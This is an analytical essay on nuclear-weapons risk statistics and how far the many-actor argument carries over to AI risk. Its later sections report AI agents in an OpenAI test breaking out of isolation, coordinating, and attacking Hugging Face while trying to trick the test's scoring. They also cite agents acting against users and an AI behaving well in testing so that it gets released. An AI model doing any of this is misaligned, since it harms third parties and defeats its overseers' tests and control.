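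The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported, from records that Abrams had cited, that the Pentagon was removing about 5,000 people a year from nuclear weapons work for drink, drugs, psychological trouble and other problems. That is about 4 per cent of the 120,000 with access. Screening therefore caught many unsuitable people after they had started the job, and presumably missed others, but the removals are not evidence that any of them wanted to start a war. Abrams worried far less about one man "running amuck at the controls" than about tired, drunk or ill people doing dangerous work badly.

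He also cited a finding from the early 1960s that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when assigned to sensitive duties. The two officers who seem to have come closest to unauthorised use, the major at Kunsan and Savitsky on B-59, fit that pattern, and probably neither would have been identified as dangerous a month earlier.

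## What does non-use by so many hands say about the risk from each?

In the early 1960s about 1,000 people or small groups could have used a nuclear weapon at any moment, and none did so without orders. If there had been that many for 30 years, the average risk from each would probably have been below 1 in 10,000 a year. But 30 years without unauthorised use are consistent with a total risk of up to about 10 per cent a year, and that limit would be the same if only ten people had been able to act.

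### How small risks add up

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who advised the Pentagon, expected a nuclear weapon to explode by accident because "the laws of probability virtually guarantee such an accident" (quoted in Schlosser). Rowan (2015) notes in *A Perfect Record* that no warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite a number of close calls.

According to the many-actor argument, which applies Morgenstern's reasoning to people, catastrophe becomes more likely, and eventually nearly certain, as more independent actors become able to cause it.

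Suppose each actor has the same probability, p, of using a nuclear weapon in any one year. The chance that he gets through the year without using it is 1 − p. If the actors behave independently, the chance that nobody uses a weapon is 1 − p multiplied by itself once for every actor in every year. For N actors over T years, the chance of at least one use is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Suppose p, each actor's annual chance of using a nuclear weapon, is 1 per cent. Nine actors, the present number of nuclear states, would have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one use in 80 years. With 1,000 actors, the chance of getting through a single year without a use would be about one in 23,000. The record of non-use therefore rules out a risk of 1 per cent each for that many independent people.

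The argument also needs p not to fall too quickly. If the total risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of a use would stay below about 14 per cent over any period, however long. The risk from each person may well have fallen during the Cold War. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958), a study for the RAND Corporation, proposed locks on the weapons themselves, and the United States began to fit them four years later.

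### What a record of zero can rule out

An event that has never happened may still have a substantial probability, but the length of the record limits how high that probability can plausibly be. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the yearly risk at which a record with no events would have had only a 5 per cent chance. For n years without an event, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

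In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler applied this test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got an upper limit of 8 per cent a year. The limit falls if the record is longer or the risk is divided among more states or people.

| Whose risk | Exposure without an event | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world's, from any nuclear use since Nagasaki | 81 years | 3.6% |
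| One nuclear state's, on average | About 500 state-years | 0.6% |
| One person's, among those able to fire a weapon | 1,000 people × 30 years | 0.01% |
| One American's, among all with access to nuclear weapons | 1.65 million person-years, 1975–1990 | 0.0002% |

The 500 state-years are the sum of the years each country has had nuclear weapons, from 81 for the United States to 20 for North Korea. The last row uses the yearly totals of screened American personnel from Abrams (1991), *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. Assuming 1,000 people for 30 years is generous, because the number fell to around 100 by 1985. A more realistic exposure might be half as large, which would double the limit to 0.02 per cent.

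These are upper limits, not estimates. A true risk of zero would fit the record equally well.

The limit of 0.01 per cent a year for each person is no more reassuring than the world's 3.6 per cent, because 1,000 people at that limit make a total of 10 per cent a year. That total is higher than 3.6 per cent only because it is based on a 30-year record instead of an 81-year one. The total would be the same for any number of people. If ten people had been able to act during those 30 years, the limit would be 1 per cent each, and with 10,000 people it would be 0.001 per cent each.

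The fact that no one started a nuclear war limits only the product of N, the number of people who could have, and p, the average chance that each would. The larger N was, the more reliable each person must have been on average. If we learned that N was 5,000 in 1962, a higher number than we had thought, we would have reason to think better of the average officer but not to change our view of how close the world came to war.

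Dividing the record into close calls has the same limitation. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies thirteen occasions when a nuclear weapon came close to exploding by accident or without authority. Since none did, the chance of an explosion on each occasion was probably below about 21 per cent. At 21 per cent each, thirteen close calls in 81 years give an upper limit of just over 3 per cent a year, close to the limit we started with.

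The number of people would matter a great deal if we had separate evidence about p, the risk from each person, or if p stayed the same while the number changed. If p did stay the same, the risk of unauthorised use fell by about nine-tenths between 1962 and 1985. We cannot confirm this from the record, because there were no unauthorised uses whether the number was high or low.

### One crisis, many people

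So far we have treated each person's decision as independent, but the same events reach many people at once. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an American airbase shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off an alarm linked to nearby bases. Because of a flaw in the system, one base received the signal for the start of nuclear war, and fighters with nuclear weapons were rolling down the runway when the base commander managed to stop them (Dumas, 2001, *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*). The false alarm had given a whole group of pilots the same reason to think that war had begun.

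To see how much such a common cause matters, suppose a dangerous crisis comes once in 20 years on average. In a crisis each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of using a weapon without orders, and at other times nobody does. The yearly risk is then the 5 per cent chance of a crisis multiplied by the chance that at least one person acts during it. Each person's risk averages 0.005 per cent a year, so we can compare the result with the same average risk spread evenly over time.

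| People able to act | Total yearly risk if they are independent | Total yearly risk if they act only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.48% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 5.0% |

The two columns hardly differ when there are few people. They diverge once there are enough people that several might act in the same crisis, because a second unauthorised launch in the same week would not start a second war. The crisis column cannot exceed 5 per cent, because there is no danger in a year without a crisis. This ceiling would rise if adding people also made crises more frequent, which seems unlikely when one country trains more missile crews but quite possible when another country acquires the bomb.

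Crises also weaken the evidence from non-use. At one every 20 years, there have been about four since 1945, so if all the danger came in crises, the record contains four trials, not 81. Four crises without a launch rule out only a launch probability above about 53 per cent per crisis. The 0.1 per cent in the example is invented, but the Cuban crisis alone does not exclude it, because a thousand people with that chance each would have got through such a crisis without a launch about 37 per cent of the time.

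A real crisis can also increase the number of people able to act and the chance that each will do so. On 27 October 1962 an American U-2 on an Arctic flight strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to escort it home. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, points out that, because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear missiles instead of their conventional ones. He quotes political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that the only control left was "the discipline of the individual pilots". The F-102s never met the Soviet fighters.

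Screening may also weaken in a crisis. Abrams found that by 1991 the rules described the American screening scheme as "a peacetime program" that might be impractical to follow in war. He concluded that unscreened people might control nuclear weapons during a crisis.

### When several people have to agree

A common cause has the opposite effect on crews whose members must all consent. Suppose three officers must each accept an order as genuine, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being fooled by a false one. If they judge independently, the chance that all three are fooled is one in a million. If whatever fools one also fools the others, the chance is 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times as great.

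The true chance must lie somewhere between these, but even rare shared mistakes can account for most of the risk. Suppose only one in a hundred of each officer's mistakes comes from something that deceives all three, such as a forged message with the right codes. The chance of a joint mistake is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if the officers judged separately, and adding a fourth officer would barely reduce it.

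For a given average risk per person, shared causes make it less likely that at least one of many people acts alone and more likely that a whole crew acts together. By 1985, most of the people who could have started a nuclear war without an outside code were in submarine crews, so the risk of a crew acting together had become more important.

Having more people check a decision may add little safety if they all expect the same thing. Dumas gives the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board in July 1988. The crew had been warned to expect an attack and were already fighting Iranian gunboats. They took the airliner for a fighter diving at them, although their own data correctly showed it climbing. They also misread its civilian identification signal and missed the flight in an airline timetable that clearly listed it. They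 missed all these chances to find the mistake because they shared the same expectation. The weapons weren't nuclear and the captain didn't need several officers to consent, so this is an analogy and not a test of nuclear procedures.

Dumas also worries about "group psychosis", in which a deluded but charismatic leader draws sane followers into his beliefs. His examples are cults, such as Jim Jones's followers in Guyana. He thinks a missile submarine would suit such a leader, since the captain controls the crew's living conditions and the crew has no outside contact for months. But unlike cult members, sailors do not choose their leader for his ideas, and navies can rotate crews and commanders, as Dumas recommends. He concedes that a full case is unlikely. An ordinary false message to a tired crew seems a much more plausible danger.

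### The least reliable people

The limit of 0.01 per cent a year is an average, and nobody knows how widely people varied around it. Suppose 999 officers each had a one-in-a-million chance of using a weapon in a given year, while one had a chance of 1 per cent. The total risk for the year would be about 1.1 per cent, and the one officer would account for about nine-tenths of it. Removing him would reduce the risk far more than removing 500 of the others.

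A surprising number of officers could still have posed a substantial risk, even though none used a weapon without orders. If, over the whole Cold War, 28 officers had each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that none did. A low average risk therefore doesn't show that every officer was safe.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the more extreme result that when rivals race to build a risky technology, the most reckless one alone sets the level of risk because the others match him. Nuclear officers had no such reason to copy their most reckless colleague. His share of the total risk depended on how much more reckless he was than the others and on whether he could act alone.

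Screening removed about 4 per cent of American nuclear personnel a year, but it missed some dangerous people. Abrams reports that about 1,000 people at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State had certificates of reliability. In July 1989 one of them, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in their home. The following January a technician on the *Michigan* shot two shipmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. The Navy classed both men's jobs as "critical", meaning that together with others they could have caused a launch. A later investigation found that the second man was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

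Two killers among about 1,000 people in seven months is a rate of more than 0.2 per cent, at least 20 times the limit for unauthorised nuclear use. The comparison is limited, because Abrams chose Bangor for its unusually bad year and neither man is known to have had any interest in the missiles. But the murders do show that a certificate could not guarantee a low p. Neither technician could have launched a missile without the officers who held the keys, and this requirement protected the public better than the screening did.

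Forgetfulness can be dangerous too. According to Dumas, a British pilot on a NATO exercise over West Germany in the 1980s shot down an RAF aircraft because he forgot that he was carrying live missiles. He had followed the routine of eight years of training flights, on which he normally carried none. A pilot with nuclear weapons would have had more steps to go through and more reminders of what he was carrying, but p still has to include absent-mindedness as well as malice and madness.

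### Would anyone be left to count?

It is also hard to draw comfort from the past because, if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would now be counting the years without one. Philosophers call this problem observer selection. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) argue in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that allowing for it suggests a higher probability of nuclear war than the historical record does.

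If the risk of a war that killed everyone had been 10 per cent a year, humanity would have had about one chance in 5,000 of lasting 81 years. But anyone alive at the end of that time would find no such war in the records, just as they would if the risk had been zero. On this view, we can't infer anything about how likely such a war was from the fact that it didn't happen.

One could treat our being alive today as evidence that the risk was low, since we were more likely to survive if it was. The objection is that we would not be here to observe the alternative. This dispute is about how to reason from one's own existence, and more historical research will not settle it.

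The problem nearly disappears for smaller uses of nuclear weapons. Hundreds of millions of people were alive to record the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a single missile fired by a rogue crew would also have left plenty of witnesses unless it had led to a war that killed everyone. The size of the correction depends on how often that would have happened. If one unauthorised use in ten had ended humanity, survivors could have observed the other nine, and the upper limit on the world's risk would rise only from 3.6 to about 4 per cent a year. If half had ended humanity, it would rise to about 7 per cent. A war that killed half the human race is an intermediate case, because fewer people, though still billions, would be left to look back on it.

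Most first uses would probably not have killed everyone, so the lack of any unauthorised use is real evidence about the people who had the weapons, but much weaker evidence about how likely the worst kind of war was.

### Published estimates

Baum and colleagues searched the literature and found only about ten studies that modelled or quantified the probability of nuclear war. The best known are by Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and by Barrett and colleagues.

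Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, sets out the approach he first published in 2008, which breaks the path to war into four steps. An event occurs that could set off a crisis over Cuba, the event does set one off, someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis, and that use grows into full-scale war. One then multiplies the rate of the first step by the probabilities of the other three:

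0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year

The first number comes from three such events in 50 years: the missile crisis, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba, and the NATO plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missile crisis passed the second step. The last two ranges are judgements, since no crisis has gone that far. Baum and colleagues object that three events are a very small sample, and that with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

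Engineers use similar methods for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, though Hellman accepts that applying them in depth to deterrence requires much more research. The chance that a crisis leads to war is the hardest number to estimate, and even men who sat in the same meetings during the missile crisis disagreed about it. Hellman records that McGeorge Bundy put the odds of war at one in 100, while Kennedy reportedly thought they were between one in three and even. With one such crisis in 50 years, the yearly risk would be 0.02 per cent by Bundy's odds and 0.7 to 1 per cent by Kennedy's, which is at least thirty times higher.

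By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler method, which put the risk of full-scale war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 per cent. He argued that 10 per cent was almost surely too high, because the chance of avoiding war for 60 years would then have been less than one in 500. He thought 0.1 per cent too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. The first argument is sound and uses the same reasoning as the test from zero events, but the second is only an intuition. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for 60 years would have been 94 per cent, so the record fits that figure at least as well as it fits 1 per cent.

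Barrett and colleagues studied a different path, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch in response. They used American data from 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 warnings a year were serious enough for officers to hold a first conference. At most two a year reached the next level. They had almost no cases for the remaining steps, so they gave each unknown a range of values and drew from those ranges 10,000 times by computer.

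| Estimate | What it covers | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman (2008) | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues (2013) | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9%, mean 2%; 90% range 0.02–7% |
| Hellman (2020) | Full-scale war from all causes | About 1%; range 0.3–3% |
| Baum and colleagues (2018) | Fourteen routes to nuclear war | No estimate |

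Another study, by Lundgren in 2013, put the risk at 1.4 per cent a year, according to *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, an online collection of such figures. Several estimates fall near 1 per cent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They all have to fit the same record without a war, which excludes much higher figures, and otherwise they depend largely on judgement.

The top of Barrett and colleagues' range, a 7 per cent annual risk of inadvertent nuclear war, is no longer easy to believe. They tested their results against 37 years without such a war, and 7 per cent was just low enough to fit that record. The record since 1975 now covers 51 years, which lowers the limit to about 5.7 per cent a year if the warning systems have stayed much the same.

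Crises also concentrated the danger in their model. They assumed that a Soviet or Russian crisis with the United States would most likely occur once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. Crises therefore took up less than 0.2 per cent of the time but produced roughly half the risk. This is partly because they assumed that weaker evidence of an attack could lead to a launch during a crisis. But they treated the timing of false alarms as random and most other unknowns as uncorrelated. If crises also made false alarms more frequent, as Baum and colleagues expect for some kinds, crises' share of the risk would be higher still.

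None of these models calculates the risk of unauthorised launch from the number of people able to carry one out. Barrett and colleagues treat unauthorised launch as a separate route to war and exclude it. Baum and colleagues include unauthorised detonation among their fourteen routes and observe that people with the authority and capacity to launch differ in how inclined they are to do it, but they include no term for the number of such people and give no probability. Two of the other studies they list model what happens when nuclear weapons spread to more states.

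The number of people is implicit in the third of Hellman's four steps, the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon once a crisis has begun. Part of that chance could be calculated from a count of those people. At the invented figure of 0.1 per cent each, 100 people would give a 9.5 per cent chance of unauthorised use in a crisis, close to the bottom of Hellman's range of 10 to 50 per cent. A thousand people would give 63 per cent, above that range. A real estimate would require knowing how likely an officer was to act without orders in a crisis, and how far his colleagues would have been acting on the same mistaken report.

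## What does the nuclear count say about AI risk estimates that multiply by actors?

The nuclear record shows that risk need not rise in proportion to the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that AI will be as safe, because armed forces chose the people who handled nuclear weapons and ordered them not to act on their own, while AI companies earn money by releasing their systems and may not know which ones are dangerous. Anyone who uses a risk figure from nuclear history also has to say whether it applies to a state, a crew or a person, because confusing these can turn a few per cent into near certainty.

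### More actors, more variety

Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives a careful version of the many-actor argument. He considers AI systems that are highly capable, can plan, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Once a few actors can build such systems, he expects more to gain the ability unless somebody prevents it. These actors will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be too confident that their system is safe, and others will care more about profit than harm to society. Even if most are careful, a larger number makes it more likely that at least one is not.

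This version doesn't require every actor to pose the same risk. If one developer in 50 were reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer would be about 10 per cent in a group of five and 64 per cent in a group of 50.

Carlsmith qualifies the argument in two ways. The safety of different systems may be correlated, for example because building a safe one is easy for everybody. If it is very hard, having few developers offers little protection. He also notes that the same reasoning applies to many industries, and that what goes wrong in them is an empirical question. Drug companies compete fiercely but haven't abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and pressure from customers. In nuclear forces, too, many people could have done great harm, and institutions kept the risk from each of them low.

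Carlsmith reaches his own estimate by breaking the path to catastrophe into six claims and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, not by multiplying a risk by a number of actors. In 2021 he put the risk at about 5 per cent by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. The number of actors is one of several things that affect whether somebody deploys a dangerous system, so his total would probably fall only a little if nuclear history weakened the many-actor argument.

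He also describes a danger with no close nuclear parallel, in which many uncoordinated AI systems each do limited harm that adds up to a catastrophe. The formula for "at least one" unauthorised launch doesn't fit this case, because no single system would be enough to cause the catastrophe and stopping any one would make little difference.

Researchers have recently paid more attention to who the additional actors would be. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the present course to lead to the open release of highly capable models, and eventually to terrorists gaining dangerous abilities. Threats of retaliation don't deter people who are willing to die, so countries would need a working defence against each new weapon. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development,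 and their forecast is more pessimistic than many. But they identify a real weakness in the nuclear comparison, which is that the nuclear record includes no period when terrorists had the weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add up kinds of risk instead of actors. Their five kinds include AI systems seizing power, people misusing systems that obey them, and one country attacking another to stop it from getting powerful AI first. Five independent risks of a hypothetical 2 per cent each would total nearly 10 per cent. They acknowledge in a footnote that the risks may not be independent. For example, evidence that AI systems reliably obey people makes a takeover less likely but may make misuse more likely, because an obedient system is more useful to a dictator.

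### Well-meaning people who act alone

The actor who causes the harm may have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some important step alone. They show that if each person follows her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because the person who most overestimates the benefits can go ahead despite the others' caution. They call this the unilateralist's curse. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* gives the release of rabbits in Australia as an example.

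Suppose 15 laboratories could each publish a piece of harmful research, and each has a 25 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they make their mistakes independently and act on their own judgement, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.75^15, or about 99 per cent.

Game theorists reply that a laboratory's choice matters only if none of the other 14 publishes. In that case, the others have presumably all judged the research harmful, so a laboratory that trusts their judgement as much as its own should hold back too.

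But if every laboratory always held back, a laboratory could learn nothing about the others' opinions from their silence, and might as well follow its own. The stable result is between always publishing and always holding back. If the research is initially as likely to be good as bad, and publishing harmful research is as bad as withholding beneficial research, a laboratory that thinks the research beneficial should publish only about 15 per cent of the time. The chance that harmful research comes out then falls to about 43 per cent, and stays close to that however many laboratories there are.

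So the curse depends on people failing to allow for each other's judgement. But 43 per cent is still a poor result, and the same rule would block good research about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the 15 would approve the harmful research less than 2 per cent of the time. The reply also assumes that the laboratories want the same things, know how many others face the choice and respect each other's opinions, which is far from true of competing AI companies.

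Another objection, made in the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who act without permission do more good than harm. The essay points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the conformity they recommend. This is a fair point about most research and inventions, but it is less persuasive where one mistake could kill millions of people, because a society can't learn from that mistake and do better next time.

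The major at Kunsan, who would have launched without an order so that he could protect his men, is a nuclear example of the unilateralist's curse. Armed forces tried to prevent such launches by making inaction the default, so that even an officer who was convinced that war had begun had to wait for an order. This extreme form of deference required a recognised authority, and no one has that authority over all the world's AI developers.

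### Who could cause an AI catastrophe?

There are at least four kinds of actor to count in AI, and none has a reliable total.

| Actor | What they could do | Number in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build the most capable models | Build a dangerous system and use or release it | At least five, perhaps 10 to 20 |
| Staff with enough access | Release, copy or misuse a model without permission | Unpublished, probably hundreds or more |
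| Users of open-weight models | Run and modify a model without supervision | Unknown, possibly millions |
| AI agents | Take harmful actions that nobody asked for | Tens of thousands in a single test |

The five companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All five have worked with the research nonprofit METR on trial assessments of the risks from their models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The higher figure, which allows for other companies, including Chinese ones, is a guess, as are the figures for staff and users.

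A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, it loses control over who uses the model and cannot take the weights back.

Open-weight models generally trail the best private ones, and the length of that lag affects the risk more than the number of downloads today. If the lag were a year, a new dangerous ability would stay with a few companies for about that long. Then anyone with suitable hardware could have it, and the number of actors might go from ten to a million in a day. A shorter lag would give everyone else less time to prepare a defence.

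The last row of the table would have seemed far-fetched a few years ago. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to do this. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about the test's scoring system so they could trick it.

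Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. By then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

Counting companies gives a single actor here, which had not decided to attack anybody. Counting models gives at least two, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and counting agents gives 700. The figure of 700 is also misleading for predicting what happens next, because the agents did not decide independently. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

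Many of the agents were copies of the same model, and they were working on similar problems and reading the same messages. Many also had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. According to Forlini, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22 per cent of the test. It isn't clear how much each of these causes contributed, and agents built on different models might have behaved the same way after reading the same messages. But once one agent had found a way in, hundreds switched to the attack within hours.

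A formula from survey statistics shows roughly how much a correlation like this matters. If r is the correlation between any two of n agents, the group provides about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, 700 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Similarly, a million uneventful runs of one model are weaker evidence of safety than a million independent tests would be, because every copy may have the same flaw that nothing has triggered yet.

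At most about 50 of the 533 agents did not quickly join the attack, and this did not stop the others, because the agents did not need each other's consent. On a submarine, by contrast, one officer could have prevented a launch by refusing to hand over his key.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the attack was not a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that it still felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months before, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Other researchers may judge it differently. Agents had behaved similarly before. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

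### How far does the nuclear record reassure?

The nuclear record is good evidence against one simple form of the many-actor argument, in which each new actor adds the same substantial risk. Either the people who could have started a nuclear war posed very little risk on average, or the risk was concentrated in a few crises that the world was lucky to survive.

The nuclear count should make people more cautious about claims that catastrophe is inevitable once enough actors have a dangerous technology. In nuclear forces, the people who added to the count were trained and supervised, and they worked with colleagues. An organisation that could afford another missile crew could usually also afford to check the crew's members. If AI developers become more careful as their number grows, perhaps because governments start to license them, the total risk could fall while the count rises.

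But there are several reasons to doubt that such a low risk per person carries over to AI.

First, an air force chose its missile officers and removed thousands of people a year whom it no longer trusted, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't choose who downloads them. We can therefore infer very little from the average missile officer about the most dangerous person among a million unscreened users.

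Launch officers also had orders and incentives not to fire, while AI developers have incentives to deploy. A missile officer could do his job without ever firing, and firing without an order would have brought him no benefit and probably his own death. An AI company that never releases anything goes out of business. Carlsmith lists several reasons to deploy a system: profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, the hope of curing diseases and the fear that a competitor will get there first. A developer must decide whether to deploy every time it finishes a new model, while most launch officers never faced a situation in which they might have fired.

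The biggest difference may be that every launch officer knew what a warhead would do, whereas an AI developer could release a dangerous system believing it was safe, especially if it had behaved well in testing. Carlsmith points out that a system with aims of its own might behave well during tests because this would get it released. We can therefore learn little about this danger from the nuclear officers' restraint, since restraint only helps if people know that what they could do is dangerous.

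Nuclear accidents are a better comparison for this kind of ignorance. Crews flew with bombs that they had no intention of setting off and whose designs might have contained hidden faults. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion by accident, which is mildly encouraging. But engineers could take a bomb apart and test its components, and they understood how it worked much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

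Competition may also make each actor more dangerous as the number grows. Carlsmith describes a possible loop in which one developer cuts back on safety to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and the first then cuts back further. Nuclear states had arms races too, but one American missile crew gained no advantage by being less careful than another.

On balance, the nuclear record is most useful for estimating the risk from trained staff inside a few well-run AI companies, who resemble launch officers in some ways. It is much less useful for the companies' own deployment decisions, and hardly useful at all for anonymous users or AI agents.

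### A risk per state is not a risk per user

The easiest mistake in applying the nuclear case to AI is to multiply a figure for one kind of actor by the number of actors of another kind.

Suppose a million people download an AI model that a skilled user could turn into a weapon of mass harm. Someone estimates the yearly risk by taking the average nuclear state's risk of using a weapon, which is up to 0.6 per cent a year, and applying it to each user. At the upper figure, this gives 6,000 expected catastrophes a year. Even with only a thousand users, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be 99.8 per cent.

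This is wrong because the 0.6 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. It also covers a whole state, including its leader's decisions and the actions of all its crews. If a state had 300 people able to use a weapon, a state risk of 0.6 per cent would mean an average of 0.002 per cent for each. And unlike a person with an armed bomb, a person with a downloaded model would usually have to spend a long time turning the model's help into a weapon, and would probably fail.

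The mistake can also make AI look too safe. The limit for one person able to use a nuclear weapon was about 0.01 per cent a year. Multiplying that by ten AI companies gives a total of 0.1 per cent, but this treats each company as one person, when it has staff who might leak a model, managers who might misjudge one, and AI agents that might do something nobody intended.

A sounder calculation gives each kind of actor its own risk and adds a separate term for a failure that would affect everyone at once:

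yearly risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − d)^D × (1 − a × s)^U

Here c is the chance of a shared failure, such as a flaw in a method that every developer uses. D is the number of developers, and d is the chance that a given developer causes a catastrophe by itself. U is the number of outside users, a is the chance that a given user tries to cause one, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

Suppose that one in a million of the example's million users tries each year and that 1 per cent of attempts succeed. Suppose also that ten developers each carry a risk of 0.2 per cent, and that the chance of a shared failure is 0.5 per cent. The total is then about 3.4 per cent a year. These inputs are invented, so the total is not an estimate, but they show how the number of actors affects it. Doubling the users would raise the total to 4.4 per cent, and doubling the developers instead would raise it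 to 5.4 per cent. The chance of a shared failure would stay the same in both cases.

Staff and agents have no terms of their own because d already includes what happens inside a company, so separate terms would count the same risk twice. To study them separately, one could split d into parts, much as one can split a state's nuclear risk into the risks from its leader, generals and crews.

The formula still simplifies a good deal. It treats users as independent, although one successful attack might inspire others or show them how. It also keeps d fixed as D grows, which would be wrong if competition made developers careless. Nuclear history can help us choose which terms to include, but we can't get their values from it.

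### Would nuclear safeguards work for AI?

Most measures that reduced the number of people able to use a nuclear weapon withheld something essential: first the nuclear core, then a code, and on American submarines a key in a safe. For AI, the equivalent is the model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests can refuse a request or close an account, so a million users have much less power than they would if each had a copy of the model.

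This safeguard fails if somebody steals the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a determined state from doing so. They rated the companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale and thought quick fixes were very unlikely to raise it to four or five within a few months. Theft of weights is also harder to remedy than theft of a warhead. Soldiers can see that a warhead is missing and search for it, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place and can keep making more copies.

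Securing a model's weights also doesn't restrain anyone already inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had not released the main model involved. They were a little like the Minuteman crews before 1977, who already had the code in their launch centre. Guarding one company's weights doesn't stop another company from training a similar model either, whereas an air force could lock all of its missiles.

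The two-person rule and the submarine officers' separate keys required more than one person to consent. An AI company could similarly require several people to approve a release, including some whose pay doesn't depend on it. Several companies could also agree not to release a certain kind of system unless all of them judged it safe. The EA Forum lists group decisions, prior discussion and deference to others' views among the remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

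Joint approval inside a company adds less protection than the number of signatures suggests. The signatories read the same test results and work for the same employer, so they would probably all miss anything the tests missed. An agreement between companies would bring in people with different information, but companies that didn't join could still release their models. It might also raise problems with competition law, a question Barnett and Scher leave open. A rule about releases would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during an internal test. To cover internal tests, the rule would have to require several people to approve running powerful models, which would be slow and expensive for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time.

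Outside evaluators can look for dangers that a company has missed or would rather not mention. The nearest nuclear example is the congressional tour of NATO bases in 1960. The visitors didn't answer to the generals, so they were free to recommend locks on the weapons. Their advice had an effect because Kennedy adopted it.

The investigation of the July attack shows how far AI evaluators are from that position. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company agreed the questions with them, set the dates they could study and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They could not question the unreleased model that was most involved. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimated that they used about $400,000 worth. They wrote that they had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, which influenced some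 of their decisions about the text, but they stood by their conclusions.

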